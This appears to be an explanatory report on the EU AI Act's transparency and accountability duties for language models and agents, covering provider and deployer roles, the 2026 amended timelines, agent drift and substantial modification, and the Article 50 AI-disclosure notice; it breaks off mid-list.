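# The EU AI Act's transparency and accountability duties and the practice of deploying large language models and agents

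## What the Act requires of language models and agents, and from when

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, the last in August 2028. As a regulation, it binds companies and public bodies directly, without needing national laws to implement it. It also applies to companies outside the Union if they place an AI system on the EU market or if their system's output is intended for use in the Union. It does not cover purely military systems, systems solely for scientific research, or private use at home.

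*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the most demanding duties but kept the Act's structure.

### A product-safety law with a chapter on models

Most of the Act follows the pattern of EU law on lifts, toys or medical devices. A manufacturer checks its product against legal requirements before sale (the conformity assessment), attaches a CE marking, and then answers to a market surveillance authority, which can demand documents and take the product off the market. In the AI Act, the product is an AI system, defined as any machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers" from its input what to produce, such as text, a forecast, advice or a decision. The definition appears with all the 2026 changes in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made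 to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

How much a provider must do depends mainly on what the system is for. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* sort systems into four groups by risk. A few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, are illegal. High-risk systems may go on sale only with risk management, documentation, logs and human oversight. A system is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas including employment, education and law enforcement, or if it is a safety component of a product under one of the laws in Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs third-party assessment. Chatbots and generators of synthetic content come under the lighter transparency rules of Article 50. For all other systems, the Act requires almost nothing beyond supporting the AI literacy of staff. When the Act was proposed,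 this group was estimated to make up 85% of all systems. The groups can overlap, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and applicants must also be told that it is a machine.

Sorting by use works well for software with one purpose. The maker of a CV-ranking program can state what the program does, test it for that, and write instructions. A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. It has no single purpose and will draft a contract, debug code or rank CVs depending on what a customer types, so it is impossible to tell from the model alone whether it belongs in Annex III.

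Chapter V of the Act sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models. These apply to whoever makes the model, regardless of what customers do with it. All providers must document their models, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk.

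### One agent, two regulated objects

The Act treats a model as a component of an AI system. According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs ahead of the articles, models "require the addition of further components", such as a user interface, before they become AI systems. On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. To make an agent, a developer puts the model in a loop. Software gives the model a goal, and the model's reply names a tool to use, such as a database search or an outgoing e-mail. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and the loop continues until the task is finished, with little or no human involvement between steps. The model provides the ability to read, plan and write, while the tools, the permissions, the standing instructions and any point at which a person must approve a step are components of the system around it.

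When one company makes the model and another makes the system, the Act regulates the model and the system separately and holds each company accountable as a provider, usually under different supervisors. The Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models. Under the amended Article 75, it also supervises a system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and its model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and finance. National market surveillance authorities supervise all other systems.

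The Act does not define an agent. The 2026 amendment introduced the term "Agentic AI", but only in Annex XIV, a list of codes that certification bodies use to state which kinds of system they are competent to assess. The list places the term under "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes", although another code already covers generative systems based on general-purpose models, which include most agents built on language models. This matters little, because the Act's general definition of an AI system covers agents anyway. That definition includes systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments". The definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse also covers a system's interaction with other AI systems.

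An invented example shows how the roles are divided. A model maker sells access to a language model over the internet. A software firm builds a recruitment agent on it. The agent reads each application, compares it with the job description, answers applicants' questions in a chat window, scores the candidates and drafts the letters. An employer buys the agent and uses it to screen 400 applications for a vacancy. One applicant is rejected and wants to know why.

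The model maker is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The software firm is the provider of an AI system, and also a downstream provider because its system uses someone else's model. The employer is the deployer, and the applicant is what the Act calls an affected person. Recruitment screening is a high-risk use, and the law firm Skadden's *AI Act State of Play* (2026) lists it as an example of the uses whose rules the amendment postponed. Roles can change, and an employer that resold the agent under its own name would become a provider.

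### The duties and their dates

The table lists the Act's main transparency and accountability duties. Where a cell gives two dates separated by a slash, the first applies to Annex III uses such as recruitment and the second to AI in Annex I products.

| Article | Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Technical documentation | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 Dec 2027 / 2 Aug 2028 |
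| 12 | Automatic logs as a built-in function | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 Dec 2027 / 2 Aug 2028 |
| 13 | Instructions that let deployers understand and use the output | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 Dec 2027 / 2 Aug 2028 |
| 14 | Design for human oversight | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 Dec 2027 / 2 Aug 2028 |
| 19 | Keeping the logs under its control | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 Dec 2027 / 2 Aug 2028 |
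| 25 | Information and help along the supply chain; rules on who becomes the provider | Original and new providers, suppliers of models and tools | 2 Dec 2027 / 2 Aug 2028 |
| 26 | Use as instructed, oversight, monitoring, keeping logs, notices to workers and affected people | Deployer of a high-risk system | 2 Dec 2027 / 2 Aug 2028 |
| 27 | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some deployers in credit and insurance | 2 Dec 2027 |
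| 50(1) | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | System provider | 2 Aug 2026 |
| 50(2) | Marking generated content | System provider | 2 Aug 2026; 2 Dec 2026 for systems on the market before 2 Aug 2026 |
| 50(3) | Notice of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | 2 Aug 2026 |
| 50(4) | Labelling deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 Aug 2026 |
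| 53 | Model documentation, information for downstream providers, copyright policy, summary of training content | Model provider | 2 Aug 2025; 2 Aug 2027 for models on the market before 2 Aug 2025 |
| 55 | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Provider of a model with systemic risk | As for Article 53 |
| 72 | Monitoring after release | Provider of a high-risk system | Formally 2 Aug 2026; probably without effect before 2 Dec 2027 / 2 Aug 2028 |
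| 73 | Reporting serious incidents | Provider of a high-risk system | As for Article 72 |
| 86 | Explaining individual decisions | Deployer of an Annex III system | Formally 2 Aug 2026; probably without effect before 2 Dec 2027 |

The provisions in the last three rows, Articles 72, 73 and 86, are in Chapter IX, as the table of contents in the European Commission's *AI Act Explorer* shows. The general start date of 2 August 2026 still governs that chapter, because the amended timetable, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III (Articles 6 to 27). But all three provisions apply only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is postponed. The natural reading is that they have no practical effect until December 2027, since no system counts as high-risk before then. This fits the amended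 Article 72, which gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan. The amending regulation does not address the point, though, and a rejected applicant could argue the opposite from the wording of Article 86, which refers simply to "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III".

As of early December 2026, the Act's duties fall unevenly on the parties in the recruitment case. The model maker has had to provide documentation since August 2025, or will have to from August 2027 if its model is older than that. The software firm must ensure that applicants in the chat window know they are dealing with a machine, and must mark the text its agent generates. If the agent was already on the market on 2 August 2026, the firm had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. Content generated before August does not need to be marked retroactively, according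 to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The employer, whose use of the agent affects people most directly, has almost no duties under the Act so far apart from the literacy duty. The applicant probably has no right to an explanation under Article 86 yet, though data protection law may provide one.

Enforcement is also recent. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when enforcement starts for the model duties, the prohibitions, the transparency rules and AI literacy. Article 101, which sets the fines for model providers, did not apply before that date, so providers could not be fined under it during the model duties' first year.

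December 2027 will not bring every recruitment agent under the high-risk rules either. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market before its start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The recitals count from the first unit of a given "type and model", so later copies of an old system enjoy the same grace period. (If public authorities are the intended users, the provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

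The rule is easy to apply to a lift component that doesn't change after it leaves the factory. It is harder to apply to a hosted agent, because the developer may rewrite its standing instructions every week and will replace the underlying model when the model maker retires it. The amendment does not define a significant change for agents like this. If a new model counts as one, most agents will lose their grace period within months. If it does not, the software firm could keep selling its 2026 agent for years without logs or technical documentation. On the wording of Article 111(2), the applicant would also lose the right to an explanation, because the exemption is from the whole Act.

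Other sources may give the wrong dates. Papers from before July 2026 normally give 2 August 2026 as the start for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for products. Some official pages have also been out of date. On 25 August 2026, a month after the amendment took effect, one answer in the European Commission's FAQ still gave 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older high-risk systems and 31 December 2030 as the date for those in public authorities, while another answer on the same page gave the new timetable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* is otherwise reliable, but one passage gives December 2026 as the new date for the whole marking duty in Article 50(2). The extra months apply only to systems already on the market.

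### Guidelines, codes of practice and harmonised standards

The articles are short and general. For example, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires logs of events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after release, and to the deployer's own monitoring. For most systems, it doesn't specify further details, such as whether an agent's log must contain every tool call or the text the model produced between two calls. Three kinds of document, which differ in legal weight, are meant to supply them.

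The Commission's guidelines set out its own interpretation of the Act. They don't bind courts, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. Ignoring them is still risky, especially for model providers, because the AI Office is part of the Commission and will presumably follow them when it enforces the Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, by late July 2026 the Commission had final guidelines on prohibited practices, the definition of an AI system, the duties of model providers and, since 20 July, Article 50. Its guidelines on high-risk classification were still in draft. It had put guidance on reporting serious incidents out for consultation in September 2025 but had not finalised it.

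Two voluntary codes of practice are relevant here: the code for general-purpose models of July 2025 and the code on AI-generated content of June 2026. Providers and deployers can sign the second to help demonstrate compliance with the transparency rules, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft explains. According to Recital 41 of the amending EU regulation, the codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A provider may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, while a provider that does not sign has to show compliance in some other way. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure under the Act. If the Commission finds the code on AI-generated content inadequate, however, it may still lay down common rules, which would bind everyone.

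Harmonised standards are voluntary too, but they carry more weight. European standardisation organisations write them at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to conform with the requirements it covers, so in practice the authority has to show that something is wrong. This is very useful to a software firm with no regulatory department, because the standard specifies what to build to achieve "appropriate" traceability. The standards for high-risk systems were late when the legislators amended the Act, and the law firm Cooley gives that as the main reason for deferring the Annex III date. Until the standards arrive, a provider preparing for December 2027 has to work from the Act's articles, drafts of the standards and its own judgement.

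### Four kinds of shortfall

Practice can fall short of the Act's aims for four different reasons, and each calls for a different response. In the recruitment case they look like this:

- The duty is not yet due: the software firm sells an agent without event logs in 2026, and Article 12 does not apply before 2 December 2027.
- The meaning of the duty is unsettled: the firm replaces the underlying model in 2028 and cannot tell whether that is a significant change of design.
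- The technique is missing: the agent puts a hidden statistical mark in a three-sentence rejection e-mail, and the mark does not survive rewording.
- The organisation has not done the work: four months after Article 50(1) began to apply, the chat window still opens without any notice that a machine is answering.

Only the last of these is plainly a breach. An unsettled duty needs guidance or a court ruling, a missing technique needs research, and fines would do little to solve either problem. The distinction also affects how to interpret evidence of what companies do. For example, a 2025 survey that found recruitment tools without logs would be evidence of how well prepared their makers were, but not of whether they broke the law.

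Gaps are harder to sort by cause in real cases because one gap can have several causes. A firm without logs in 2026 may be waiting for the standard or may not have started, and outsiders cannot tell which until the duty applies. For new Annex III systems, the duty applies from 2 December 2027, and any gap that remains after that date must have one of the other three causes.

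## Who is responsible: model makers, system providers and deployers

Duties under the Act depend on the roles defined in Article 3, and a company can change role without meaning to. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The definition, which Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces, excludes anyone who uses the system "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". A downstream provider is a provider whose system integrates an AI model, whether the model is its own or another company's.

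Under these definitions, a company that sells no software can be a provider, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. The person who writes the code can have no role. If the employer in the recruitment case pays a contractor to build an agent, puts its own name on the agent and runs it in-house, the employer is both provider and deployer. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring agent on a model bought from another company is also both.

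### How a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 lists three events that turn a distributor, importer, deployer or "other third-party" into the provider of a high-risk system. The Commission's help site carries the amended text as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. The events are:

- putting one's name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- making a substantial modification to such a system, if it remains high-risk afterwards;
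- changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose assistant, so that it becomes high-risk.

Employers usually put their own logo on the chat window that applicants see. Few applicants would take the employer for the maker of the software, but the naming rule in Article 25 doesn't mention confusion or resale, so on a strict reading the logo could be enough to make the employer a provider. The parties may allocate the obligations differently by contract, but the text leaves open whether such a contract binds the authority or only the two firms.

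The rule on purpose depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Suppose a company licenses a general assistant, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs through a fixed template, and gets back a ranked shortlist. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not changed the assistant. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, as part of a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. This is relevant because the paper argues for keeping routine updates out of the rules.

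After any of the three events, the original provider is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system", though it remains responsible for the copies its other customers use. It must give the new provider documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Substantial modification is the hardest of the three to apply. Article 3(23) defines it as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Whoever makes such a change needs a new conformity assessment. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to judge existing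 staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

Smaller changes are harder to judge. The retailer might use the unaltered system for all its vacancies, or retrain it every year on the latest applications, which could shift accuracy between demographic groups. It might lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model. Schnurr leaves all four cases open because the answer depends on what the vendor's original assessment covered. A vendor can therefore either do more work at the start by having its system assessed for a wide range of uses and settings, or describe the system narrowly, in which case more of its customers will become providers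 when they adjust something.

### When a modifier becomes the provider of a model

A separate test applies to general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working measure is whether the modification uses more than one third of the compute that trained the original. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a threshold of one third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 for any other.

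Few firms that adapt models will come near this threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, and the threshold is a third of that, about 2.1 × 10^24. If the software firm in the recruitment case fine-tunes this model on 100 million tokens of HR text, it uses about 4.2 × 10^19 operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. The firm is still the provider of the recruitment agent, because the compute test only concerns who provides the model. A firm that only adds tools and standing instructions uses no training compute, but it is also the provider of its system.

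Compute is a rough measure of how much a model has changed. Fine-tuning with little compute can remove a model's trained refusals, while fine-tuning with much more may only add a language. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports criticism that the compute threshold is both too broad and too narrow. It adds that the threshold does not bind courts, unlike the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, which is in the Act itself.

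### An employer ranks candidates with an assistant whose terms forbid it

Suppose a recruiter pastes 40 CVs into a general-purpose assistant and asks for the best five, although the assistant's terms of use prohibit recruitment decisions. Who counts as the provider of a high-risk system depends first on how well the assistant's maker has excluded this use.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, address whether a maker can exclude high-risk uses through its terms of service. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a blanket clause would not be enough if the maker's documentation, programming examples or marketing make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The maker would have to exclude them "clearly, concretely and coherently" in all its materials. A company that advertises its assistant to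 HR departments but forbids recruitment in its terms of service would probably fail this test. The assistant would then be high-risk from the start, with the company as provider and the employer as an ordinary deployer.

If the exclusion holds, responsibility under Article 25 seems to fall on the employer, because it used the assistant for a purpose the maker ruled out. The employer would need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software it can't inspect, and the exclusion would free the maker from having to help under Article 25(2). Schnurr notes that a separate duty on suppliers in Article 25(4) has no such exception, so it is unclear whether the maker is entirely free of obligations. Realistically, the employer could only stop using the assistant this way or buy a product made for recruitment.

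One can reasonably argue that a single recruiter with a chat window doesn't modify the system's intended purpose, because only a provider can specify that purpose and a customer who ignores it is misusing the product. The employer would then not be a provider, the maker would have a valid exclusion, and nobody would owe the 40 applicants the high-risk duties. That result is hard to reconcile with the aims of Annex III. The opposite reading is also awkward, because a low threshold could, as Schnurr warns, turn a great many deployers into providers. Schnurr describes HR staff who rank candidates by hand but have the assistant summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees.

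Article 6(3) may take the milder uses out of the high-risk class. A provider can declare an Annex III system not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm and only does, for example, a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Summarising a CV might qualify, but ranking candidates almost certainly would not, because the exception doesn't cover profiling, and scoring people on their likely performance at work is a standard example of profiling in data protection law. Under the draft guidelines, an agent also can't qualify on the basis of its individual steps if the combined system fails the test.

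None of this guidance is final. The Commission missed its legal deadline of 2 February 2026 for the classification guidelines. Its consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the planned adoption date. No adoption had been reported by early December. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* also lists guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification among those the Commission must write. Paul, Weiss expected the guidelines on the value chain in the second or third quarter of 2026, and they also appear to be outstanding. Companies trying to work out their role have a year left before the answer matters, but the meaning of the rules is still unsettled.

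### A consumer's agent deals with strangers

A private person might use an agent to write to landlords, haggle with sellers of second-hand furniture or complain to an airline. That person is not a deployer under the Act, so nobody has a deployer's duties, and the user has no obligations under the Act to the people the agent contacts. The agent's provider still has its own duties, including those on disclosure, though whether an agent must say on whose behalf it acts is a separate question. Other law, such as contract law, still applies to the user.

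The exemption depends on the activity, so a user can be exempt for one use of an agent and not for another on the same day. A freelance designer is exempt when the agent answers friends, but is a deployer when it answers clients. Using it to let out a spare room is somewhere in between, and the definition of a deployer contains no test for mixed use.

Parents might use an agent to rank applicants for a job as their child's nanny. Recruitment is an Annex III use, but hiring a nanny for one's own household looks like personal activity, so the parents are probably not deployers. Article 25 also applies to any "other third-party" that gives a system a high-risk purpose, and on its wording this could make them providers. A court would be unlikely to accept that reading, because it would exempt private people from the lighter duties of deployers but impose the heaviest duties, those of providers.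 The applicants would then have only the protections that the agent's provider had adopted voluntarily, unless the provider had advertised the agent for hiring.

### Agents from several firms act together

When one company connects systems from several vendors, each system may pass its own assessment while the combination causes harm. Schnurr describes a hospital with four such systems. One estimates each patient's surgical risk. Its score feeds a second system, which advises on anaesthetic doses, and a third, which raises an alarm if a patient deteriorates on the ward. A fourth uses the third system's output to allocate beds. The vendor of the risk system then recalibrates it on newer patients, following a change plan it declared in advance. The update is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives scores outside the range its vendor tested, and it may perform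 worse although nobody has changed it.

The draft classification guidelines address part of this problem. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that they extend the high-risk class to interconnected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That makes it harder to avoid the rules by splitting a recruitment process among five agents that each look harmless, but it does not identify the provider of the combined system. The hospital is the obvious candidate, because it assembled the system and put it into service for its own use. The hospital could object that it only connected four assessed products it had bought, and that it lacks the vendors' knowledge of how each behaves.

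Even the number of systems is uncertain. Nannini and colleagues consider an agent that delegates work to three specialist agents for retrieval, coding and e-mail. If the specialists are only internal components, there is one system and one assessment. If their makers also sell them separately, there may be four. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs from them. This works for suppliers the provider knows, but Nannini and colleagues point out that no such agreement can exist when an agent finds a tool in an online registry and connects to it while running.

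Agents can also interact without anyone having connected them. For example, an applicant's personal agent might fill in the employer's forms and answer the recruitment agent's questions. Each provider is then responsible for its own system, but the software firm must still account for such interactions when it assesses foreseeable misuse. The firm would find it hard to argue in 2028 that it did not expect applicants to use agents.

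An assistant can end up in a high-risk use that neither its provider nor the company deploying it chose. For example, a company gives its staff an assistant that can plan, use tools and access all internal systems, and a manager asks it to "sort out the staffing problem in Lyon". The assistant compares employees' records and recommends whom to move, which is a high-risk use because it evaluates workers. Schnurr considers the Article 25 rule on changed purposes badly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour. Without better guidance, it is safer to treat the company as the responsible party, since it decided which records the assistant could open.

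### The argument that drifting agents cannot comply

All these roles assume that somebody can say what the system is and when it changed. Nannini and colleagues argue that for some agents this isn't possible, and they conclude that providers cannot lawfully sell such agents for high-risk uses. Their argument has four premises:

1. A provider may place a high-risk agent on the market only if it can show that the agent meets the Act's requirements, including those on logs, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.
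2. Some agents change after release in ways that the provider did not foresee in its assessment and that may amount to a substantial modification.
3. If the provider can't trace such changes, it can't tell whether the agent still behaves as it did when assessed.
4. A provider that can't tell this can't show that the agent meets the requirements.

In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues called this the current legal position, but the high-risk rules were not due to start until August. After the amendment, the argument has no legal effect on Annex III agents before December 2027. What counts as a modification will matter for older agents too. Recital 177 of the Act equates the "significant change" that ends an older system's grace period with a substantial modification, so an agent that drifts far enough could lose its exemption.

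**Which changes has a provider foreseen?** Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The table applies this rule and the definition in Article 3(23) to common changes in agents, drawing on the analyses by Nannini and colleagues and by Schnurr.

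| Change | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Choosing among documented tools, retrieving documents, adapting within one session | Foreseen, if the provider tested and documented it |
| Updating the model's weights from users' data | Foreseen only if the provider fixed the change and its limits in advance |
| Memory that builds up over many sessions | Unsettled, even if the provider has set limits |
| A new tool added by the developer | Substantial if it brings risks that the assessment did not cover |
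| A tool the agent finds and connects to while running | Outside the assessed set of tools, with no guidance |
| A new model behind the same interface | Depends on its effects and on whether the assessment allowed for replacements |

Memory is the most difficult of these. A recruitment agent that stores notes on past hires may gradually come to favour applicants who resemble them, even if no one updates the agent. The provider can limit how far the agent drifts but can't predict how it will drift. Nannini and colleagues describe it as an open legal question whether the provider has "foreseen" such drift. On Schnurr's reading, which is more generous to providers, performance changes from continued learning can stay outside the modification rules if the provider anticipated them and they remain within the limits of its risk assessment.

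Silent model updates also raise the question of who modified the system. If the model maker replaces the model behind an unchanged interface, the software firm's agent may score applicants differently even though the firm changed nothing. Read literally, Article 25 could make the model maker the provider of the recruitment agent, because it is a third party that has substantially modified the agent. Holding the software firm responsible is more sensible, since it chose to build on a model that can change without notice. It could have asked its supplier for a fixed version, or for advance warning in the contract.

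It is debatable whether drift is a "change to an AI system" at all. The concept of modification comes from general EU product law, and the Commission's *Blue Guide* to that law sets three conditions for software. An update must alter the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not anticipate, it must change the hazard or increase the risk, and someone must then make the modified product available or put it into service. An agent whose code, model and tools stay the same has had no update and no new release. An objector can therefore argue that it is the same product responding to new inputs, and that the duty to monitor systems after release is the right way to deal with any harm.

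Nannini and colleagues accept that the *Blue Guide* test fits drift badly and call the mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework. But the argument for holding the provider responsible hardly depends on Article 3(23), because the requirements on accuracy and oversight apply throughout the system's life even if drift never counts as a modification. A provider that doesn't know how its agent now behaves will struggle to show that it meets them.

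Schnurr would keep routine updates outside the modification rules, because a strict reading would discourage providers from improving their systems. To deal with gradual change, Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. This would help when a developer edits the standing instructions every week, but less when the changes come from memory, because there may be no list of updates to add up.

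Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath that proposes an index of agent stability and finds that drift in multi-agent systems is measurable, though not linear. They also describe how a provider could save versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at fixed intervals, compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassess it when the difference passes a set limit. The argument concerns only drift that nobody can trace, so it does not apply to a provider that does this successfully.

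Drift is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the recruitment agent shortlists 62 of 200 women in one month and 54 of 200 in the next, a fall from 31% to 27%. Even if the agent had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. A standard statistical test would need about 2,000 women in each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. A single employer will rarely have that many. The software firm might, if it can pool results from all its customers. It can also run the same test applications through the agent every week. A provider that makes the effort can therefore detect much of the drift that a deployer would miss.

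Testing has limits too. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent with *k* tools and *n* steps has up to *k^n* possible sequences of actions. With ten tools and six steps, that is up to a million, before counting the different inputs to each tool. But nobody tests ordinary software exhaustively either, and a provider can reduce what needs testing by removing some of the agent's abilities. An agent without permission to send e-mail can't send it, whatever its memory contains. Nannini and colleagues recommend this kind of restriction, which is enforced outside the model.

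It is unclear whether a failure to trace drift amounts to non-compliance. The provider must show conformity, which supports the last premise, but several of the requirements are matters of degree. Article 15 calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 14 for oversight proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy. Without harmonised standards, it is hard to say that a given amount of untraced drift is too much. Nannini and colleagues weaken their own conclusion when they write elsewhere that a provider does not have to solve these problems before release, but only address them to the degree the requirements demand. For a recruitment agent, the provider would also make this judgement itself, since most Annex III systems need no outside assessor. The argument might therefore not be tested until an authority asks for the file.

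The Act's existing definitions do not settle how much an agent's memory may alter its decisions before its provider needs a new assessment. The legislators made the definition of an AI system technology-neutral so that they would not have to amend it for each new design. It expressly covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and Article 43(4) deals with continued learning. One could therefore argue that agents need no rules of their own and that providers need only apply the existing ones. Nannini and colleagues agree with much of this, and their own argument depends on the Act covering agents.

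The argument is strongest for providers that let a high-risk agent accumulate memory, find new tools and switch models without keeping versions or a baseline. From December 2027, such a provider will be unable to explain adequately to an authority what it is selling. The provider of an agent with a fixed set of tools, limited memory and a pinned model version is in a much better position. Nannini and colleagues do not show how many agents on the market belong to each group, so their conclusion does not establish that high-risk agents in general are unlawful.

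### Assigning duties by function

Some researchers assign responsibility by the work each party does rather than by its legal role. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies and 12 regulatory and standards documents and combines the results into a "layered accountability architecture framework" for applications of language models. The framework has four layers: provenance, application logic, human oversight, and governance and redress. Traceability, clear roles and continuous monitoring apply to all four.

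The review distinguishes four groups. Providers supply the model's weights and decide on its alignment and release. Integrators build the retrieval, instructions, tools and interface around the model. Deployers set policy, allocate roles and fit the system into a workflow. Overseers scrutinise the system. In the recruitment case, the software firm would be the integrator, whereas under the Act it is a provider, like the model maker. A separate term for integrators is useful because many of the changes in the table above happen in their part of the work.

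The framework also assigns specific decisions. For example, a system can check what share of the claims in an answer its reference documents support, and send the answer to a person if the share is too low. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a clinical answer with three of four claims supported, which goes to review because its score of 0.75 is below the threshold of 0.85. A lower threshold means less work for reviewers but more errors for patients. The framework treats the choice of threshold as a decision about accountability, places it in the second layer, and requires a record of the reasons. In a recruitment agent, the equivalent would be the software firm's threshold for sending a doubtful CV summary to a recruiter.

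The framework wrongly states that the Act's high-risk obligations have applied since 2 August 2026. Its literature search ended in March 2026, before the amendment. The paper describes the framework as a synthesis "rather than a validated artefact", so there is no evidence yet that organisations using it trace errors faster or correct them more often. The framework's groups also don't match the Act's tests for when an organisation changes role. An employer that rewrites the agent's scoring instructions is doing an integrator's work, but under Article 25 it becomes a provider only if the rewrite is a substantial modification or gives the agent a new high-risk purpose.

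## Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Under Article 50(1), a provider whose AI system is intended to interact directly with people must design it so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Article 50(5) requires this information to be clear and distinguishable, and to reach people no later than their first interaction. Since 2 August 2026, the duty has also covered older recruitment agents that are exempt from the high-risk rules.

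The most detailed reading of Article 50 is the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), which contains the non-binding guidelines of 20 July. On that date the Commission approved their content but did not formally adopt them. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), it would adopt them once all translations existed, and they would apply only from then. The Commission has probably adopted them since. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 of the 24 official languages (Romanian is missing), but the only publication date on the page is 20 July. Article 50 applies with or without the guidelines.

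### Which systems need a notice

The European Commission breaks the duty into four elements, and a system needs a notice only if it meets all of them:

- It is an AI system. Out-of-office e-mails and rule-based automatic replies are not.
- Its provider intends it to interact, which means that both sides can send something and respond to it. The AI may make the first move, and one message with one reply is enough. A spam filter doesn't interact with anyone.
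- The interaction is direct. If a customer service worker uses an AI tool to help write a reply, the customer is dealing with the worker.
- The other party is a natural person, which includes someone acting for a company. Background traffic between machines doesn't count if its output isn't meant to reach a person.

The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI has two exceptions. One covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, although a police chatbot that takes reports from the public still needs a notice. The other covers cases where it is obvious that the system is an AI. To rely on this second exception, a provider has to work out who is likely to encounter the system and whether an average member of that audience would recognise it as an AI. The European Commission limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". Coding assistants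 available only to professional developers and internal assistants for trained staff qualify, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website does not.

A provider can't use the exception if the audience includes children, elderly people or others for whom the AI is less obvious, and the audience of almost any consumer product does. In the recruitment case, anyone can apply for the job, so the software firm needs a notice in the chat window even if most applicants would guess that they were talking to an AI.

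### What counts as a notice

Providers can choose the form. A greeting, a label next to the input field or a spoken sentence at the start of a call will normally do. The European Commission lists several forms that are insufficient on their own:

- a statement found only in the terms and conditions, a web address or the documentation;
- a watermark or metadata that people can't perceive;
- an ambiguous word such as "assistant", or a human-like character that may mislead;
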